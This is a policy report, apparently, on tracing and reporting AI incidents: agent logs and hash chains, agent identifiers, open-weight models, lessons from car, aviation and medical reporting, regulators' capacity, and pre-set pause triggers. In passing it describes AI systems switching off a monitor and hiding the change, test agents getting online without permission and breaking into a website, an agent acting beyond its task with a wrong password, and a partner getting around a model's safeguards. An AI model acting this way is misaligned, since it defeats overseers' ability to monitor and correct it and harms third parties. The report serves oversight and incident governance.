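Current law leaves many changes unrecorded. In New York, developers must publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer writes its own criteria for what counts as one. In the EU, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment. Developers of general-purpose models must give some documentation to the companies that build on them, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's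 landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. That duty could naturally be extended to include notice of changes, at least to application providers.

Companies could publish only the version number and date in these notices, and keep the full instructions and filter settings for investigators. This would address their likely objection that the notices reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around filters. New York already allows this compromise for its transparency reports, where developers may redact sensitive passages but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The software that releases an update can also write the notice, so frequent small changes need not create much work.

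### What an agent's logs contain

A chatbot's log can be little more than a question and an answer. An agent works in a loop, and several companies may record parts of each turn:

1. A person gives the agent a task. The application provider records the account, the time, the instructions and what the agent may do, and assigns the run a number.
2. The application sends text to the model. The host records the customer, the model version, the number of tokens and sometimes the text.
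3. The model proposes an action, such as opening a web page. The application provider records the proposal and whether a filter or a person approved it.
4. A tool, such as a browser running on another company's servers, carries out the action. Its operator records the destination, the time and the result.
5. The website receives the request and records the time, the page, any login and the internet address it came from.

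Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task is finished. If each step produces one log entry, a task with 200 actions leaves 800 entries split among four organizations, none of which has the complete record.

As with stored prompts, contracts mostly determine how long these records are kept. A tracing rule could treat the text of conversations separately from basic facts such as the account, time, version and destination. Those facts are often enough to find the right account, and they take up far less space than the text. Keeping them for a year would still create a revealing record of what people do with their agents, though less revealing than a year of conversations.

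Logs are useful as evidence only if nobody has altered them. A common protection is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. Each entry's hash also includes the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The log's owner could recalculate the whole chain after an edit, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, for example every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the contents but can later prove that they changed. Hashing doesn't help if the software failed to record an event or recorded it wrongly. The agent also must not be able to write to the log, since it could otherwise add false entries with valid hashes.

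### What the law and federal guidance require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, companies must work out which events are relevant.

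appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, and that Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's own control, so neither requires anyone to assemble the full chain.

The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the rules will not cover a general-purpose agent that books travel or edits websites, unless somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose. They are also designed for systems in use, so they would add little to the records of a developer's internal training runs.

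In the United States, most of the guidance is either voluntary, like the federal practices of October 2026, or aimed at the government. Rao and colleagues cite a White House memo for federal agencies, M-25-21, that refers to continuous monitoring of AI. A 2021 cybersecurity memo, M-21-31, required agencies to keep most security logs for 30 months, five times the EU's minimum for high-risk AI, with the logs readily searchable for a year of that time.

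### Tracing one action back to an account

Suppose that at 2:17 a.m. on 14 March 2027, someone logs in to a clinic's booking website with a receptionist's password and cancels 312 appointments. Staff discover the cancellations when the clinic opens.

Its server log shows the login, the time and an internet address. Public records show that the address belongs to a company that rents remote browsers to AI agents. Many customers share the address, and the company sends about 50 requests a second through it. If the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds either way, the number of requests that could match is

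50 requests per second × 4 seconds = 200

The browser company also records which website each session visits. Only one session visited the clinic's site, and it belongs to a scheduling app.

The app's provider looks up the session number and finds the agent run. A dental practice had asked the agent to clear its calendar for the following week. The practice shares a receptionist with the clinic, and her notes contained passwords for both booking sites. The agent used the clinic's by mistake. The investigators now know which account was responsible and have a fairly innocent explanation, neither of which they would have got from the internet address.

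The host's records also include the model version. The app had moved to a new version two days earlier, and the change notice shows that its developer had shortened the instructions about confirming deletions. The app's provider can now search for other customers whose agents deleted things without asking. Without a version number in the logs, the clinic's case might have looked like an isolated mistake.

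The trace worked because the clinic noticed within hours. Suppose the clinic keeps its logs for 90 days, the browser company for 14, the app's provider for 180 and the host for 30. If the clinic had noticed after 20 days, the trace would have stopped at the browser company, even though the other three would still have had their logs. Some victims of the 2026 break-ins heard about them much later than that.

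A longer minimum retention period would help, as would a duty to save matching records as soon as a credible report arrives. US law already lets a government agency require communications companies to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while the agency obtains a court order. A similar power for agent logs would need clear limits. The clinic has good reason to learn that a scheduling app was responsible, but the app's provider should not have to reveal a customer's name to any website that complains.

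Companies could avoid most of the work of matching log entries by passing a shared identifier along with each request. Software engineers often do this already to find faults in large systems, using a web standard called Trace Context, which attaches a random identifier to a request as it moves between services. If the browser, the app and the host had all recorded the same identifier, the companies could have matched the entries without comparing clocks. Each run should get a new identifier, because websites could use a reused one to track a person's agents across the internet.

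### Agent identifiers

With an identifier, a website can see during the interaction that it is dealing with an agent and whom to contact about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed identifying each running instance rather than each model, because one model may be working on millions of tasks at once. The ID could link to information about the system, such as its safety certificates and past incidents.

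Identifying an agent does not show that anyone allowed it to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, therefore combined three digital credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one recording what the user has authorized the agent to do. In the clinic example, the third might have permitted changes only to the dental practice's calendar. The clinic's website could then have refused the cancellations even though the password was correct.

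Websites also need a way to tell real identifiers from fakes. An agent's operator can publish a public key and use the matching private key to sign each request. The website checks the signature against the public key, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, set up a group in 2025 to standardize this method for automated visitors to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests that year. The signature shows which company sent the agent, but not which customer is using it or whether the task is legitimate.

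Standards for delegation are less mature. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a paper on identity for agents. The paper found that existing methods work reasonably well for one agent inside one organization, but less well when agents work across organizations or delegate tasks to other agents. In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on agent standards, and NIST's cybersecurity center asked for comments on a plan to demonstrate how organizations could identify and authorize agents. Neither step required agents to have identifiers.

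Criminals will leave identifiers off, and some honest users may too if websites block every agent that identifies itself. So a missing identifier won't prove much until most legitimate agents have one. Identifiers would be more useful for accidents caused by large companies' agents, because these companies have a reputation to protect and can add signatures automatically.

They could cover testing as well. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its test systems in July 2026, Hugging Face could have known within minutes whom to call. This would have worked only if the models' traffic went through the equipment that adds the signatures, which it may not have, because the models had got online by a route that OpenAI did not intend.

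### Open-weight models on private hardware

Almost all of these records depend on a company between the user and the model, so an open-weight model run on a private computer may have none of them. The user controls any logs and can delete them, and can also remove any identifier. A register entry can still help a little by showing who published the original model, but it won't show who changed it afterwards.

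The size of the model affects how many users are out of sight. The memory needed for the weights is roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive desktop computer can provide. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, or at least seven data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users of the largest open models will therefore rent hardware or buy access from a host. A company that runs the model for its customers has much the same logs as the host of a closed model. A company that only rents out the machines knows who paid, for which chips and for how long, but normally can't see the prompts.

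Download sites can count downloads of each version, require people to log in before downloading, and warn known users about a dangerous flaw. They can remove a file, but not the copies people already have. Download counts are a poor measure of use because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test may download the same file every night.

The affected website still has its own log. In the clinic example, the log would record a login and an internet address even if the agent had run on someone's home computer. Police could ask the internet provider for the subscriber's name, as they do in ordinary hacking cases, but someone who disguised the connection might be impossible to find. Without the model's version or instructions, police would also find it hard to tell an accident from an attack.

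Open-weight models are too widely used to treat as an exception. *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter's gateway. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of that traffic by late 2025. The gateway's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share elsewhere could be quite different. The study also counted only requests that went through a host, which are the ones that leave a record, so it could not measure private use.

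AI that runs on personal devices is also starting to appear in official records. Three of the 133 services that China added to its national register in September and October run generative AI on the phone itself. The regulator knows that these services exist and who provides them, but the providers' logs will not include any prompts that never leave the phone.

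## What mandatory and voluntary reporting achieved in other industries

Like AI developers, carmakers don't always learn about problems with their products. If someone crashes a privately owned car with its driver-assistance system on, the manufacturer may not find out unless the owner complains. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) nevertheless began collecting useful data on such crashes within weeks. Pilots and doctors have filed safety reports for decades, so there is also evidence of how many events these reports miss. Most of the evidence comes from case histories and official records, because a national reporting system applies to everyone at once and leaves no comparison group.

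### Cars: how NHTSA got data in two weeks

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems or automated driving systems. The order applied to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a person watches the road, and automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

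NHTSA could require reports without a new statute or rulemaking because existing vehicle safety law already let it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", as NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) explains. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

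NHTSA received its first report on an automated driving system 14 days after its order, and its first on driver assistance after 21, according to its *Summary Report* (2022). By mid-May 2022 it had reports of 130 crashes with automated driving and 392 with driver assistance, according to the Automotive Service Association's *NHTSA releases crash data for high tech vehicles* (2022). CIRCIA, by contrast, had produced no compulsory report after 56 months. It helped that NHTSA could address a short list of named companies and revise the order as it learned, with the first amendment taking effect after six weeks.

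NHTSA already had an early-warning system, but it was too slow and too narrow for this purpose. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers reported to it quarterly, only when somebody had alleged a defect, and without identifying cars that had automated features.

The order's definitions leave companies little room for interpretation. A crash is any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies must report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, but they don't have to determine whether the system caused it. The reporting deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. The order also covers prototypes that crash on public roads.

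### What the crash reports led to

In the first year, a report about a prototype's crash led to a recall of its driving software. In a larger case, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 based on four reports of crashes involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system despite its name. All four cars had crashed in sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions, and one had killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. NHTSA later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of inquiry. The reports were useful because they described the conditions of each crash, which revealed a pattern that a count of four crashes among 2.4 million cars would not have shown.

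Researchers also use the data. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes that happened with automated driving engaged. But neither the investigations nor the research shows how many crashes the order has prevented.

### Why the crash counts cannot rank manufacturers

The number of crashes a company reports depends on three things:

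reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

NHTSA receives only the number of crashes that each manufacturer reports. Suppose two manufacturers' cars each drive 100 million miles with driver assistance on. The first has two crashes per million miles and learns of 90% of them, so it files 180 reports. The second has four crashes per million miles but learns of only 30%, so it files 120. The second manufacturer looks safer because it files fewer reports, even though its cars crash twice as often.

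NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers differ in how they detect crashes. Some receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, while others rely on complaints that arrive days or weeks later. Companies do not have to report mileage or how many of their cars are on the road. Some have also confused driver assistance with automated driving in their reports.

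In 2026, NHTSA declined commenters' requests for mileage figures. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for comparing technologies, and notes that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, but without mileage figures the public cannot tell whether automated cars are becoming safer.

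The 2025 amendment reduced the paperwork. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA had found that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends, although its own follow-up often took several days to begin. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the requirement to report some minor crashes. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies, each taking roughly two hours. It estimates the total labor cost at $2.4 million, which is very little for an industry of this size.

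Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to declare, and this cut may have been a mistake. A company that files nothing may have had no crashes, or it may have failed to report them. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints, but a monthly report would have put on record the company's claim that it had no crashes.

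A fixed definition also excludes some dangerous behavior. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes an 8 July letter in which NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the order does not require a report. NHTSA has also refused to require reports of near-misses, because of the extra work for companies.

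### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports of near-misses, among other things. It grew out of the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington. A United Airlines crew had run into a similar problem weeks earlier. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only within the company.

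The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting program in 1975, but it had little success. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the program, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it voluntarily.

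They get two kinds of protection. A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar. In that case it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate, provided that

- the violation was unintentional,
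- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years, and
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The top strip of the report form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) carries the reporter's name and serves as proof of filing. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then return the strip, remove anything else that could identify the person and destroy the original. The program's director, Linda Connell, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that ASRS had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

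The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. Two analysts screen each one within five working days. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport prompted the airport to enlarge a painted X and move it. Connell also credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. By the end of 2023, ASRS had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports it had received.

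### What the aviation reports cannot show

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had almost recovered by 2023. NASA interpreted the 2023 increase as evidence of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. More flights or more mistakes could also explain it. Immunity probably skews the sample, because pilots have more reason to report an error that could lose them their license than a hazard that was nobody's fault. The reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the database as statistically valid.

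NASA also cannot make anyone act on a report. ASRS received at least a dozen reports about LaGuardia Airport in New York in the two years before March 2026 (Ellis and Hicken, 2026, *‘Please do something’*). In one, a copilot reported that controllers cleared a plane to cross a runway while another was landing, then stopped the crossing plane just in time. On 22 March, an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross a runway, and both pilots died.

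The earlier reports mostly concerned other planes, not fire trucks, and other busy airports generate similar complaints, so the reports don't show that officials ignored a clear warning. But a system that depends on other agencies to correct hazards needs a way to check whether they did, because otherwise even a dozen reports about the same airport may not lead to any correction.

### Medicine: most harm goes unreported

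The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Manufacturers must report serious problems with their drugs and devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers rely heavily on doctors to tell them about problems, so compulsory reporting can miss the same cases as voluntary reporting.

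Researchers measure under-reporting by finding adverse drug reactions in other sources, such as patients' records, and checking how many appear in the official system. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Reporting was even rarer for medical devices before hospitals had a duty to report. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA.

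For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. These figures come from different methods and countries, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. A collision with a goose is easy to notice and identify, whereas a patient's rash might come from the drug, the illness or something the patient ate. Several groups, including controllers and airport staff, can also report the same collision. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concludes that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting for AI.

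### A vaccine caught in ten months and a device missed for twenty years

Incomplete reports can still be enough. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. That difference could easily have been due to chance.

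By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, 12 of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in every 100,000 infants normally develop the condition each year. The number of cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose was therefore

1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) × (7 / 365) ≈ 15

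Officials knew that doctors report only some cases, so 12 reports could not rule out a problem, even though 12 is fewer than 15. If doctors had reported half of the cases, the true number would have been 24. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A later case-control study confirmed the link that the reports had suggested. It compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and found that the odds of the condition were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose.

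The FDA noticed the danger of power morcellators much later. Surgeons use these devices to cut up tissue, such as growths in the womb, so they can remove it through a small incision. If the patient has an undiagnosed cancer, the device can spread it. The FDA cleared the first morcellator in the early 1990s but received no report of this harm until December 2013, according to a 2017 review by the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office). In April 2014 the FDA discouraged using morcellators on growths in the womb, estimating that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for these growths had an undiagnosed cancer that the device could spread.

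The law had required hospitals to report device injuries for most of that time. But the devices had worked as designed, so when a cancer spread months later, doctors could easily blame the disease. Mandatory reporting cannot help much if the people who see the harm do not connect it with the product.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

| Condition | Cars | Aviation (ASRS) | Medicine | AI models |
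|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed unit to count | Yes, a crash with the system on | No, people may report any hazard | Partly, a suspected reaction to a product | Only for some events |
| A known amount of use | Companies do not report it | Flights, though reporting varies | Often, from doses or prescriptions | Yes, where a host runs the model |
| Someone who notices | Fleet operators usually, makers of private cars less often | Usually crews and controllers | Only if they suspect the product | Varies widely |
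| A body able to act | NHTSA can seek recalls | NASA can only alert others | The FDA can restrict a product or seek its withdrawal | Mostly missing so far |

Use is easier to measure for hosted AI models than for cars, because hosts already count tokens. An agency that asked for usage totals along with incident reports could calculate incident rates that NHTSA cannot. An open-weight model on a private computer is more like a car without a data connection, since its owner may be the only one who knows how much it runs.

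Noticing the harm is a bigger problem. Software can detect an agent that goes online without permission, much as a robotaxi's sensors detect an impact. Harm from bad advice is harder to notice, as it was with the morcellators, because it may come weeks later and the victim may not connect it with a chatbot.

AI models also change much faster than medicines. RotaShield stayed the same during the ten months it took to collect 15 reports, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Each version may therefore get too few reports to reveal a pattern, and combining reports across versions could hide a fault that exists in only one. NHTSA has a milder version of this problem with cars that update their software remotely, and cites it as a reason to collect reports monthly instead of quarterly.

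### Can AI failures be counted?

One objection to applying these precedents to AI is that AI failures have no natural unit. If a chatbot gives 50,000 voters the wrong registration deadline, that could count as one incident, 50,000, or none if every voter checked the date elsewhere. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. As an example of the resulting confusion, Dixon and Frase cite one public database that had more than 1,100 entries on AI incidents and controversies in the summer of 2023 and another that had 547 incidents that September. The databases used different classifications, so neither total could be used to check the other.

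NHTSA counted crashes, which people can recognize without agreeing on the cause, rather than "failures of automated driving", and left blame for the investigation. An AI agency could likewise count the unauthorized logins and thefts of weights discussed earlier, since logs can often show whether they happened.

Counting faults and occurrences separately would also solve the problem of repetition. Car regulators already do this when they trace several crashes to one defect and then work out how many cars have it. The wrong deadline would count as one fault with 50,000 occurrences, a number the developer could estimate by searching its logs. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could likewise go into one report that gives the number of forms submitted.

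This reply is convincing for an agent's actions, but less so for harms that are also common without AI. Vioxx, a painkiller, was on sale for five years before a randomized trial in 2004 showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Older patients often have heart attacks anyway, so individual doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. If chatbots made depression slightly more common, or software made hiring slightly less fair, incident reports would probably not reveal it for the same reason. Detecting such effects would require comparing people who used the product with similar people who did not.

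Reports of events that an agency can count should include the model version, and the agency should publish that information. NHTSA lets carmakers ask to keep the version of their driving system confidential, which can prevent outside researchers from checking whether a software update fixed a problem.

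## Who reads the reports and what they can do

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) that one of the company's models, while writing software for its own staff, switched off a monitoring program and hid the change. State law requires the report because the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but Cal OES receives only the brief notice the law calls for. Its staff then have to work out how serious the event is, whether the developer's account is accurate, who else is at risk and what should change.

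### What happens after a report arrives

Reports of imminent danger can arrive at any hour. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least four full-time people. Cal OES has an advantage because it already runs a 24-hour warning center for fires, earthquakes and other disasters.

A lack of detail is more likely to cause trouble at this stage, since later updates are voluntary in California. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause for the final report. Cal OES could also ask for the model's version number and the name of an engineer who can answer questions, both of which any developer can supply on the first day.

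Someone then has to judge how urgent the report is. A monitor might have been disabled by a faulty software update or by a model evading supervision, and it takes a person who knows how developers supervise agents to tell which. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

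Sorting reports matters because checking and investigating them takes far more time than reading them. Suppose an agency receives 20 reports a week. Reading them takes two hours each, which is a full week's work for one person. Staff check four of them against other evidence at 20 hours each, which takes two people. They fully investigate one, which takes 400 hours, or ten people working for a week. Fully investigating a second report each week would require ten more investigators.

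Staff could check the developer's account against reports from hosts, customers and other agencies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases for this purpose. These databases would not help with the disabled monitor, because only the company's logs and employees could confirm what happened. SB 53's reporting section does not let Cal OES demand logs, so it would need the developer's cooperation or some more general investigative power.

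Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes placing permanent teams of federal examiners at AI developers. An examiner who had worked at a developer for two years would notice if an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks took only two weeks. Examiners might become too friendly with the company, but they would at least know which records to ask for.

A full investigation has to reconstruct what the model did and establish whether other copies did the same. Cal OES has fallen behind on similar work, with 23 unfinished disaster reports dating as far back as 2017, according to a California Legislature analysis of a bill on disaster reviews. The bill's author blamed unclear deadlines. Reviewing a wildfire takes different skills, so the backlog does not show that AI investigations will stall. But a delay that is frustrating after a wildfire could make an AI investigation useless,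 because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

Other developers may be using the same monitoring software and would want a warning, but SB 53 does not list them among those who may receive reports. Companies also hesitate to exchange such information directly, partly because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the nonprofit Future Society's account of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, recommends a trusted intermediary that would remove names and circulate the lessons. Banks and power companies already share warnings about cyberattacks this way.

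Finally, somebody may need to make the developer fix the problem. The Future Society points out that regulators with enforcement powers often lack the technical expertise to use them, and that most of this expertise is in governments' AI safety institutes, which have no such powers. Few formal channels connect the institutes to the regulators.

### The receiving bodies

| Body | Staff and money | Powers | Published record of incidents |
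|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Large emergency agency, with unclear staffing for AI | Receives and reviews reports, while the attorney general enforces the law | First yearly summary due 1 January 2027 |
| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time employee named in September 2026, with fees from developers | Receives reports and keeps a register backed by fines | First yearly summary due in 2028 |
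| CAISI | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 | Tests models by agreement and receives voluntary reports | No yearly summary required |
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw them and fine developers | No yearly summary required for general-purpose models |

The European body is the only one of the four that can follow a report through to a remedy. New York's Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) has little time to prepare. Governor Kathy Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act about three months before reporting begins, according to local radio station WRFA. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already working on the law, and Hochul promised more full-time employees within months. Fees from developers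 should give DIGIT steadier funding than a yearly appropriation. A proposed California ballot measure would fund an AI commission the same way, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

Hiring may be harder than funding. One *Trust but Verify* writer now works at Cal OES, but another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

It is too early to say how well any of these bodies handles reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments' arrangements partly by whether officials have published records of specific incidents they received or dealt with. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official page for the Cal OES summary, lists no filing yet. The first summary should state how many reports arrived, how long staff took to assess them and how many led to a warning, even if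 none arrived.

SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and on the government to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. A state report published on 16 November makes similar recommendations. It recommends cutting the main reporting deadline to 48 hours and covering more types of incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed auditors would check developers, and the state might assign the auditors instead of letting companies choose them. A METR employee had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

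The report also recommends a power to shut down dangerous models, including those still in training or testing. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Gavin Newsom wants the legislature to pass the changes before he leaves office. Under the proposal, Cal OES would have to investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance, so it would need more staff as well as more authority.

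### Triggers agreed in advance

Even a well-staffed agency loses time if it must ask for a new law after each discovery. A legislature could instead decide in advance which measurements will trigger which responses. US stock exchanges, for example, normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, without waiting for officials to debate whether the fall is serious. AI developers' safety policies use the same idea, though a company can rewrite its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how these policies set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons, and require stronger security and safeguards as a model approaches them.

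The table sets out a possible trigger for agents that get online during training or testing.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Within 30 days, a developer confirms that agents in three separate runs went online without permission |
| Response | Within 24 hours, the developer notifies the agency, saves the logs and pauses every run that uses the affected servers. The agency warns other developers within five days |
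| Expiry | The pause ends after 30 days, or sooner if the developer shows that new controls would have stopped the original runs. The agency may renew it once, for 30 days, with written reasons |
| Appeal | An independent panel decides within five working days, and the pause continues meanwhile. Either side can then go to court |

If this rule had existed in 2026 and OpenAI had confirmed a third such run on 29 May, it would have had to pause the affected runs by 30 May, six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. The pause would have lasted until 29 June, or until 29 July if the agency renewed it. A renewed pause could have prevented the break-in if the hacking test used the affected servers and the staff involved had recognized what they were seeing.

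A milder trigger could apply to released products. For example, if a scheduled test found that more than 4% of a chatbot's voting answers were wrong, the developer would have to link every answer about voting to the official election website until a repeat test showed fewer errors.

A legislature still has to pass the trigger, which may take as long as passing any other law. But it can settle the arguments about evidence, powers and appeals before anyone needs the answers, and it can use the same rule many times.

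Most existing and proposed emergency powers lack a measured threshold. Under the AI Act, an independent scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but the alert does not trigger any particular response. California's proposed shutdown power would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and withdraw the order once the danger passed. These protections are useful, but people could spend days disagreeing about whether the evidence was compelling.

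Developers could try to game a precise threshold. If the rule depended on the share of runs with unauthorized connections, a developer with five such connections in 50,000 runs could halve its rate by adding 50,000 harmless runs. Counting the connections instead would avoid this, but a developer could lower the count by looking less carefully or by giving its agents permission to go online in every test. The law would have to require developers to search every run in which internet access was possible, and outside auditors would need to check a sample, including the permissions agents were given.

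The threshold would also go out of date as companies ran more tests. Anthropic's July review found six runs that involved break-ins. If a company ran a hundred times as many tests and the rate stayed the same, it would have about 600 such runs, and a threshold of three would trigger almost constantly. It might make sense for the threshold to lapse after two years, so that the legislature has to reconsider the number. But if the legislature didn't act in time, the protection would disappear.

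The agency would still have discretion to decide whether a developer had really confirmed a run, what counts as permission and whether to renew a pause. Critics may reasonably worry about giving an agency that much control over a company's research. But officials can have even more discretion without a trigger, as they did in June 2026.

### Two quick interventions in June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two were the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on Mythos, and Fable had been available for less than a week. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying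 to sort its customers by nationality.

The Commerce Department issued the order, the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a business partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Governments want this kind of warning from hosts. But according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and disputed that this justified withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

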